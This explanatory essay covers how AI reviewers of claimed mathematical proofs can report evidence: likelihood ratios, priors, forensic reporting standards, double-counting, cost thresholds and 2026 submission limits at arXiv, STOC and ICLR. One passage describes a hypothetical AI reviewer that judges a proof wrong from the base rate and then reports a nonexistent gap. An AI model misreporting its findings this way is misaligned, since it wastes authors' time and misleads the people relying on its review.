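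The Clay Mathematics Institute treats correctness and understanding as separate requirements. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), it describes the proof as formally verified and the announcement as a moment of "enormous historic significance". It also expects the path to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. The institute wrote its prize rules when formal verification was much less developed, but says that their principles of correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding" still hold.

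The institute hasn't said whether it will award the prize. It is deciding whether to honour an achievement and loses little by waiting, so its caution isn't evidence against the proof. An AI reviewer that took the unpaid prize as a sign of doubt would be confusing that decision with the question of whether the proof is correct.

Other mathematicians have less reason to wait. Many published theorems assume the generalized Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption without understanding why the hypothesis holds. But they do need to know exactly what Lean checked. Sutherland points out that the proof covers the generalized hypothesis only for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. Theorems that depend on the hypothesis for a wider family still have to assume it.

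## How should a reviewer combine the base rate with its reading?

Most claimed proofs don't come with code that a computer has checked, so someone has to combine the reviewer's fallible reading with a base rate, and it isn't obvious who should. The reviewer can multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio of its reading and report the posterior odds, or it can report only what the reading showed and leave the prior to whoever acts on the report.

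### Posterior or likelihood ratio

Suppose a reviewer accepts a proof from a class where 1 claim in 1,000 is correct, and its acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 6.2. It reports a posterior of 0.6%. A second reviewer reads a different proof, with a prior of 1 in 100, and finds several steps unconvincing. That finding has a likelihood ratio of about 0.6, so the second reviewer also reports 0.6%. The reports are identical, but an editor deciding which proof deserves another reading needs to know that the first reviewer's reading favoured the proof and the second's counted against it.

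A posterior also goes out of date when its prior does. If claims of some kind become ten times as likely to be right, as may have happened in 2026, posteriors for such claims from the year before need recalculating, which is possible only if the reviewer's report gives the prior. The likelihood ratio is still usable, provided that wrong proofs haven't become harder to spot.

But a bare likelihood ratio is easy to misread. Many people would take "six times as likely to be accepted if it is correct" to mean that the proof is about 86% likely to be correct, which is the base rate fallacy again. Some users also have no prior. If ChatGPT had told Allan Brooks only that its reading favoured his theory by a factor of six, he would probably have felt encouraged, even though the theory would still almost certainly have been wrong.

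A reviewer can avoid most of these problems by reporting the likelihood ratio, the prior it assumed and the resulting posterior. It might write that roughly 1 in 1,000 such claims were right up to 2025 and that its reading multiplies the odds that this one is right by about 6, which gives a probability of 0.6%. Readers who disagree with the prior can then substitute their own. A prior of 1 in 100, for example, would give 6%.

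### What forensic experts report

Forensic scientists have dealt with this problem for decades, because an expert who compares two glass fragments doesn't know what the other witnesses will say. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), which applies in England and Wales, tells experts to report how much more probable their observations would be if one side's account were true than if the other's were. The court decides which account is true. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) describes a similar approach for nearly sixty European laboratories. The institute has worked this way since 2010.

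Some of the British rules apply to proofs almost word for word. An expert may state as a fact "I found none of the material", but not necessarily that none was present. Likewise, a reviewer who can say "I found no error" can't necessarily say "there is no error". Experts may also rule something out completely when logic leaves no alternative, so a reviewer who has located a fault may rule out that the proof is correct.

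The Regulator also provides a scale for describing likelihood ratios in words. The table applies it to the AI reviewers whose error rates appeared earlier.

| Likelihood ratio | What the expert says about the observations | AI reviewers whose acceptance falls here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | No more probable under one account, so no help | Claude Opus 4.8 on university proofs (1.6) |
| 3 to 10 | Slightly more probable | GPT-5 on two olympiad problems (6.2) |
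| 10 to 100 | More probable | Three cheap models in agreement, with a reference solution (11) |
| 100 to 1,000 | Much more probable | None with enough data to show it |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Very much more probable | None with enough data to show it |

By this standard, an acceptance from Claude Opus 4.8 wouldn't have helped a court. GPT-5's 6.2 would be rounded to 6, because the Forensic Science Regulator allows only one significant figure below 10 even when the data are good. With limited data, the expert should give only an order of magnitude.

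The comparison with courts has limits. Courts reserve the verdict for judges and juries partly for legal reasons that don't apply to mathematics, and someone who asks an AI reviewer about a proof may reasonably want a verdict. The likelihood ratio depends on who tends to write the wrong proofs, so the reviewer needs to say what kind of wrong proof its ratio assumes. The British guidance similarly requires experts to state both of the accounts they are comparing.

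### Reading before seeing the context

Reporting a likelihood ratio doesn't help if the reviewer's expectations have already influenced the reading. In 2008 Dan Krane and colleagues proposed sequential unmasking to prevent this in DNA analysis. The analyst interprets the sample from the crime scene and writes down the result before seeing the suspect's profile. An analyst who has already seen the profile may pick out the features of an ambiguous mixture that match it. Later versions let analysts change their minds once they see more, but they have to record the change and the reason.

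The best-known evidence for doing this comes from a 2006 study by Itiel Dror and two colleagues. They gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the same expert had judged to match about five years earlier. The experts didn't recognise the prints. The researchers told them that these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched after the Madrid train bombings, and that they should ignore this information. Only one expert still called the prints a match. Three said they didn't match, and one said there wasn't enough information to tell.

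Five experts is a tiny sample. In a larger study in 2011, Dror and Greg Hampikian gave 17 analysts a DNA mixture from a real rape case without telling them about the case. The original analysts had concluded that the suspect could have contributed to the mixture, but they knew that another defendant had testified against him. Only one of the 17 agreed with them, while 12 excluded the suspect and 4 called the result inconclusive. This wasn't a randomised experiment, so some of the disagreement may reflect different laboratories' standards. In 2019 a review by Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko found that information about the suspect or the crime had biased examiners in 9 of the 11 studies that tested for it. There is therefore good evidence that context influences experts, but much less that sequential unmasking makes their conclusions more accurate.

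Under the British guidance, experts shouldn't see information that is irrelevant to their task, such as a suspect's previous convictions. For a proof, the closest equivalent is the author's earlier failures. Louis de Branges's record was relevant to how likely his 1984 proof was to be right, but not to whether a given line followed from the one before.

Hiding the context of a famous problem is difficult because a reviewer can recognize the problem from the theorem. The reviewer could start with individual lemmas, without names, and be asked neutrally whether each conclusion follows. It would then see the whole argument and the known barriers, which it needs to check whether the argument implies something false. It would learn who wrote the proof only after recording its findings. The author's identity affects the prior, but it can also affect the likelihood ratio, for example if the author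 is a model from the same family as the reviewer.

Nobody appears to have tested this procedure on AI reviewers of proofs. It should be easier with a model than with people, because a model can start each reading in a new session and people can't forget what they know about a case.

### Counting the prior three times

Combining several reviewers' reports is where posteriors cause the most trouble. Suppose the prior odds that a proof is correct are 1 to 1,000, and three reviewers accept it. Each acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 10, and their mistakes are independent. The posterior odds are

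$$\frac{1}{1000} \times 10 \times 10 \times 10 = 1,$$

so the proof is as likely to be right as wrong.

Suppose each reviewer includes the prior and reports posterior odds of 1 to 100. An editor who multiplies the three reports gets odds of 1 to a million. That is a thousand times lower than the odds before anyone read the proof, even though all three readings were favourable, because the editor has counted the same record of failures three times. Averaging the reports is also wrong, because it gives about 1%, as if only one person had read the proof.

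The editor can repair the calculation by dividing out the extra priors. Three reports count the prior three times, which is two too many, so the editor divides one in a million by $(1/1000)^2$ and gets 1, or even odds. This works only if the reviewers say which prior they used, and AI models often don't state one, even in their own reasoning.

An optimistic prior causes the opposite error. Suppose three models review a proof for a textbook exercise, each starting with a 95% probability that it is correct, or odds of 19 to 1. Reading the proof provides no evidence either way, so each reports 95%. Multiplying their odds nevertheless gives 6,859 to 1, which is near certainty.

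A prior can also include evidence that the editor is about to count again. The guess that 30% of claims by specialists working with AI are right is based partly on the fact that such authors usually check their proofs with AI reviewers first. If the same AI reviewer then accepts the proof for a journal, the editor shouldn't multiply the prior odds by its full likelihood ratio.

The Forensic Science Regulator uses "double-counting" to mean a different mistake, treating related findings as independent. Two AI readings that miss the same errors are related findings. An editor might apply the prior more than once and also treat the readings as independent. The first error lowers the result and the second raises it, so the editor may end up near the right answer by luck.

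### What the prior may decide

A low prior is a good reason to spend less time on a proof or to ask for more evidence before accepting it, but not to say that the proof is wrong. A reviewer that stops because of the prior should report that it didn't finish checking and how far it got.

Aaronson wrote in 2008 that if he, as a blogger, dismissed too many claimed proofs, he would be known forever as the reactionary who failed to recognise a new Ramanujan, but if he dismissed too few, he would spend his life proofreading crackpots' work. He also noted that a proof could show some of his ten signs of error and still be right.

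Some journals keep these decisions separate. Theory of Computing's *P/NP policy* says that claims to have settled P versus NP use up the time of volunteers, who have to find the errors in them. The journal still welcomes such papers, but it restricts authors who keep resubmitting after correcting only the errors that reviewers have just found. The policy uses an author's record to limit how much work they can demand from reviewers, but the verdict on a paper still depends on reading it.

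Keeping the base rate separate from the reading matters most when a reviewer is pressed to explain its verdict. If it has decided from the base rate that a proof must be wrong, it may search for an error and report a gap that isn't there. The author then wastes time on a step that was fine. A better report would be, "I found no error, but I checked only chapters 1 to 4, and claims like this are rarely right."

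### Setting the threshold from the costs

How sure a reviewer should be before accepting a proof depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let $p$ be the posterior, $A$ the cost of accepting a wrong proof and $D$ the cost of dismissing a correct one. Accepting has an expected cost of $(1-p)A$, because the proof is wrong with probability $1-p$. Dismissing has an expected cost of $pD$. Accepting is cheaper when

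$$(1-p)A < pD, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{A}{D}.$$

So the posterior odds have to exceed the ratio of the costs. Dividing by the prior odds shows how strong the evidence has to be:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \frac{A/D}{\text{prior odds}}.$$

For example, if accepting a wrong proof is nine times as bad as dismissing a correct one, the posterior probability that the proof is correct has to be above 90% for the reviewer to accept it. The earlier example of extraordinary claims used the same standard.

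The same reasoning can guide the choice between voting rules. Grayzel recommends requiring unanimity when false acceptances do a lot of harm. On that set of olympiad proofs, unanimity passed 9 percentage points fewer of the wrong proofs than a majority vote, but also 13 points fewer of the correct ones. About a third of the proofs were correct, so unanimity was the better rule if a false acceptance was at least three-quarters as harmful as a false dismissal. If only 1 proof in 100 were correct, unanimity would be better unless a false dismissal were about 70 times as harmful as a false acceptance.

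Besides accepting or dismissing a proof, a reviewer can usually ask for more checking. As an invented example, suppose an expert can settle the question in 100 hours, a false acceptance wastes 2,000 hours of other people's work, and a false dismissal loses something worth 10,000 hours. Let $p$ be the reviewer's posterior probability that the proof is correct. Accepting without the expert has a lower expected loss than calling the expert only if $(1-p) \times 2{,}000$ is below 100, so $p$ must be above 95%. Dismissing without the expert has a lower expected loss only if $p \times 10{,}000$ is below 100, so $p$ must be below 1%. If $p$ is between 1% and 95%, the expert should read the proof.

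If the reviewer had to choose between accepting and dismissing, the same costs would put the threshold at odds of 2,000 to 10,000, or about 17%. It would then accept some proofs that were probably wrong, because missing a correct one costs so much. That could be sensible, but readers who saw only "accepted" would be misled. A reviewer should therefore report its decision separately from the probability that the proof is correct, which doesn't depend on the costs.

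An inexpensive AI reviewer reduces the lowest prior at which a claim is worth checking. In May 2026, one judgment of an olympiad proof by Claude Opus 4.7 cost Grayzel about 16 cents. Suppose judging a long research proof costs a thousand times as much, or $160, and an expert's hour costs $100. The AI reading then costs as much as 1.6 expert hours. If the AI passes 90% of correct proofs and 15% of wrong ones, and the expert reads only what it passes, checking an unlikely claim takes the equivalent of about 17 expert hours on average, instead of 100. At these costs, claims are worth checking down to a prior of about 1 in 500, but still not at 1 in 1,000.

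### A worked case

Suppose a paper claims to solve a well-known problem and comes from a class where 1 claim in 100 is right. One AI model reads it and finds no error, which has a likelihood ratio of 6.2. A different model then also finds no error, with a ratio of 5. The author also supplies Lean code that follows the paper and passes its checks, with a ratio of 1,000. These ratios are only illustrative. The 6.2 is GPT-5's ratio from the two olympiad problems, and it may be far too high or too low for a research paper.

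The table follows 10,000 such claims.

| Stage | Likelihood ratio | Correct proofs remaining | Wrong proofs remaining | Chance that a remaining proof is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reading | | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| First model accepts | 6.2 | 90 | 1,444 | 6% |
| Second model accepts | 5 | 81 | 260 | 24% |
| Lean code passes | 1,000 | 81 | 0.26 | 99.7% |

The second model's ratio is 5 given that the first model has already accepted the proof. On its own, the second model might accept 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones, for a ratio of 9. But the two models' mistakes overlap, and the table assumes that the second accepts 18% of the wrong proofs the first accepted. Using 9 would have given 36% instead of 24%.

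With the costs from the previous example, an expert should read the proof at either 6% or 24%, and 99.7% is high enough to accept it. Two clean readings by AI models are therefore enough to send this paper to an expert, but not enough to accept it.

The ratio of 1,000 for Lean needs the most care. The Forensic Science Regulator doubts that a single observation could justify a ratio above 1,000 without a relevant, high-quality set of data, and nobody has such data for Lean. Lean's kernel is probably much more reliable than that, and the code is more likely to prove a different statement than to get an invalid proof past the kernel. In OpenAI's October release, the code for about 13% of the results with Lean files didn't state the paper's main theorem. If 13% of wrong proofs came with code that compiled because it proved a different statement, the ratio could be no higher than about 8, and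 the last step would raise the probability from 24% to only about 71%. So the table's last row applies only if somebody has compared the formal statement with the theorem.

### The same case with a located fault

Suppose that, after the two clean readings, a third reviewer reports that Lemma 7 fails when $n = 2$, and a fourth substitutes $n = 2$ and agrees. Under the earlier error rates for checking a reported fault, this evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 0.006, which lowers the chance that the written proof is correct from 24% to 0.2%.

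The substitution shows that the proof has an error, and the two earlier acceptances don't outweigh that. They were evidence that the proof had no error, but both models could easily have missed this one.

The first paper has a 0.2% chance of being correct, and the reviewer can say that the proof as written is wrong and identify the faulty step. The author can then try to repair Lemma 7. A claim with a prior of 1 in 1,000 and one clean reading has a similar chance of being correct, 0.6%, but the reviewer can say only that it found no error and that such claims are rarely right. Because this gives the author nothing to repair, the only useful response is stronger evidence.

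Then suppose the Lean code passes anyway. Multiplying the odds by 1,000 again would give about 67%, which is the wrong probability for both the written proof and the theorem. The written proof is still wrong, because Lemma 7 is false. The theorem is very probably true, because the code must have avoided the lemma, as GPT-6 Astra's code did when it replaced a bad factorisation with the right one. The formula fails here because it combines evidence about the written argument (the fault) with evidence about the code (the Lean check).

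A reviewer should therefore give separate results for the written proof and the code. It should reject the written proof because of Lemma 7. For the code, it should leave out the two readings of the paper, since the code makes a different argument that those readings don't support. If the prior for the code is still 1 in 100, the Lean check alone raises the probability to 91%. Checking the code with a second, independently written kernel would be an easy way to get closer to certainty.

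### How venues ration attention in 2026

Conferences and preprint servers have to make these decisions for tens of thousands of papers. arXiv, the main server for mathematics preprints, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 requests for help from its staff and moderators. On 1 October, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. The limit applies to the person submitting, not to all the authors, so telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, notes Avasthi (2026), who argues that volunteers' time shouldn't determine how much science enters the record. The limit hasn't reduced the total so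 far. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports 42,000 new papers in October.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in its field, drew about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* predicted 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, perhaps many more without new limits, and the public list of submissions has 1,665. If three of the programme committee's 99 members read each paper, every member would have about 50 to read.

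The new rules in STOC's *Call for Papers* allow each author at most five submissions. Authors have to give their names, post the paper publicly and record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes about it. They can ask for exceptions by email. The committee can also reject a paper without full review if its main ideas are too hard to find. Reviewers may use language models, but are responsible for their own judgments. (For the 2026 meeting, STOC offered authors optional AI reviews and didn't pass them on to the committee.)

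The organisers mainly worry that AI lets people solve important problems without understanding them, and then give talks in which they can't answer basic questions. The video is meant to show that an author understands the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* say that reviewers don't have to watch it, but may reject a paper because of a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

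That is a reasonable way to choose talks for a conference, but it has little to do with whether a proof is correct, so an AI reviewer that later finds "rejected from STOC 2027" in a paper's history shouldn't treat it as much evidence of an error. The same caution applies to hiring. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a group of theory faculty who want committees to consider at most three of a candidate's papers from July 2026 onwards, and to test more thoroughly how well the candidate understands them. FOCS, another leading theory conference, hasn't settled on new rules. *FOCS community survey* (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, 2026) is collecting opinions until January 2027.

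### Unknown authors with correct proofs

Limits on the number of submissions do little harm to someone with one correct proof, who needs only one. They mostly affect people who produce many papers. On arXiv, a person working alone can submit two papers a month, which would have been enough for Heegner or Royen, and a group of ten can still submit twenty if its members take turns.

The talk is a bigger obstacle. Apéry's lecture in Marseille made his audience more sceptical of a proof that turned out to be right, so a committee with STOC's rules could have rejected it for the talk alone. Liam Price, whose single prompt produced a correct solution to an Erdős problem, would probably have struggled to explain it for twenty minutes. Royen and Zhang understood their proofs thoroughly and would have had a better chance. The rule favours unknown authors who did the work themselves over those who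 relied on a model, even if both have correct proofs. Showing authors' names could also hurt people without a reputation, though making every submission public gives outsiders a chance to notice a good one.

The best figures on unknown authors come from ICLR, a machine-learning conference with far more submissions than STOC. About 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author who qualified as a reviewer. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate, but they describe many of them as excellent. For 2027, ICLR limits each author to twenty papers, only one of which can have no author who qualifies as a reviewer.

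By these figures, about one in twelve of the papers ICLR accepted came from the group without a qualified reviewer, assuming the conference gave all its other submissions a full review. A stricter rule that refused the whole group would have saved up to a fifth of the reviewing work but lost those papers. Acceptance at ICLR also depends on how interesting a paper is, so these figures don't measure how many proofs were correct. The new limit keeps a place for each newcomer, although ICLR admits that it gives newcomers a reason to add an established researcher who did none of the work.

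Venues seldom find out how many correct papers their filters remove. Employers have the same problem with candidates they screen out, and *The Candidates the Expert Never Sees* (Kahl, 2026) suggests auditing those exclusions.

For proofs, a venue could have experts read a random sample of its dismissed papers in full. A small audit would detect only a high rate of mistakes. If experts read 100 of 1,000 dismissed papers and found no correct proofs, the share of correct ones could still be as high as 3%, or about 30 papers. To show that the share was below 1 in 1,000, experts would have to read about 3,000 dismissed papers and find no correct proof. An AI reviewer could read all the dismissed papers and pass only the promising ones to experts, but the audit would then miss any correct proof that the AI reviewer also rejected.
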